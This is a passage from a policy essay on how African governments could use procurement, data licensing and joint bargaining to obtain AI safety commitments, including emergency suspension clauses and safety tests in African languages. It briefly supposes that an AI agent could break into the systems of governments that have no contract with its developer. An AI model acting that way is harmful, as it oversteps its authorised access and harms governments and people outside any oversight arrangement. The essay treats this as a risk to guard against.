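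African buyers can also switch to Chinese open-weight models. This helps them bargain over price but not over safety, because those models may be less safe. They might do better to join a larger market in its demands. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain market access, allAfrica reported. If Europe imposed this condition, African governments could do the same, though Europeans would have largely written the terms.

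Almost all new recordings of Hausa or Wolof have to come from Africans, but this gives them limited bargaining power because anyone can copy a public dataset and companies can pay for new recordings. Google, for example, funds a hub for more than 40 African languages, according to Tombe and Kilungu. Withholding data would mostly leave Hausa speakers with worse AI. It would be more promising for a language group to license new recordings only to developers that publish safety results in that language.

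Data workers are easier to replace. After moderators sued Meta in Kenya, a contractor employed people in Ghana to do the same work. Even if all African countries agreed on minimum pay, companies could hire in India or the Philippines, or use AI to label the data.

Africa has plenty of sunlight, land and geothermal heat for data centres, but so do other regions. A host government's bargaining position improves once a company has built there, because the company cannot move a power station to another country. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Investors know about it and may demand guarantees before building, as G42 reportedly did in Kenya, and they can still move the chips elsewhere.

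### Public contracts

A government can set conditions on what it buys without needing allies. For example, Mia Mottley has demanded that Barbados be able to cut off a model in an emergency. An honest supplier would give up little by agreeing, because it should rarely have to honour the clause, and it would lose the sale by refusing.

Suppose Ghana's health ministry buys an AI agent to manage appointments in 500 clinics, under a contract that lets the ministry suspend the agent immediately without penalty. To use this right, the ministry must route every request through a connection it controls, and clinic staff must practise working without the agent. If staff can't manage without it, switching it off would stop appointments across the country, and both the ministry and the vendor would know that the ministry was unlikely to do so.

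A supplier may offer a small country a standard contract and refuse to change it. Several governments buying together would be harder to refuse. African governments bought together during the COVID-19 pandemic, when an African Union task team led by Strive Masiyiwa, the founder of Cassava, arranged a joint purchase of up to 400 million vaccine doses. Many doses came later than Africans needed them, but African states showed that they can pool their orders when the need is obvious.

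### Why joint bargaining is hard

Foreign governments make separate offers to African countries. The United States promotes packages of American chips, models and software. In 2024 China promised Africa about $50 billion over three years, partly for digital technology. The United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa in November 2025. Europe also offers money for infrastructure. Competing offers can help a country get a better price, but a government that expects a data centre from one of these partners has a reason not to join a collective demand that might annoy that partner.

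African countries also compete with one another. Suppose Kenya and Rwanda both want a data centre worth $10 million a year to its host. If neither offers a tax break, each has an even chance of getting it, worth $5 million on average. If only Rwanda offers a $4 million break, it wins and keeps $6 million. If both offer the break, each can expect only $3 million. Each country does better by offering the break whatever the other does, so both offer it and end up worse off than if neither had. Countries could drop safety conditions for the same reason if companies found them costly.

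The African Union could help countries hold out together, but it cannot stop a member state from signing its own deal. The tax campaign avoided this problem because an African state gained nothing by leaving the bloc and voting with the OECD, whereas a country that drops a condition on AI may gain a data centre.

### What to ask for

African governments should base their demands on the leverage they have. A contract could require notice of any serious incident within 72 hours of discovery. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in almost four weeks after discovering it. But a contract protects only the buyer, and an agent can break into the systems of a government that has bought nothing. For those cases, the African Group could ask for Guterres's framework to include a duty to notify all affected countries.

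Safety tests in African languages would also be cheap for a developer. Finding the small difference in dangerous health advice described earlier takes 1,550 questions per language, so testing 25 languages would require checking 38,750 answers. If a qualified speaker earns $100 a day and checks 100 answers in that time, this would cost about $39,000 per model. A buyer could require these results before signing a contract and again after each major update.

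A role in evaluating models is harder to secure through a contract, because the most important tests take place before a model is on sale. African governments could use their votes to ask for one, and they can offer raters and local knowledge in return. They might start by asking for a second African member, after Kenya, in the international network of AI safety institutes. Developers and the American government would probably resist giving African governments access to unreleased models, especially those with dangerous cyber abilities, and none of Africa's current sources of bargaining power seems strong enough to overcome a refusal.
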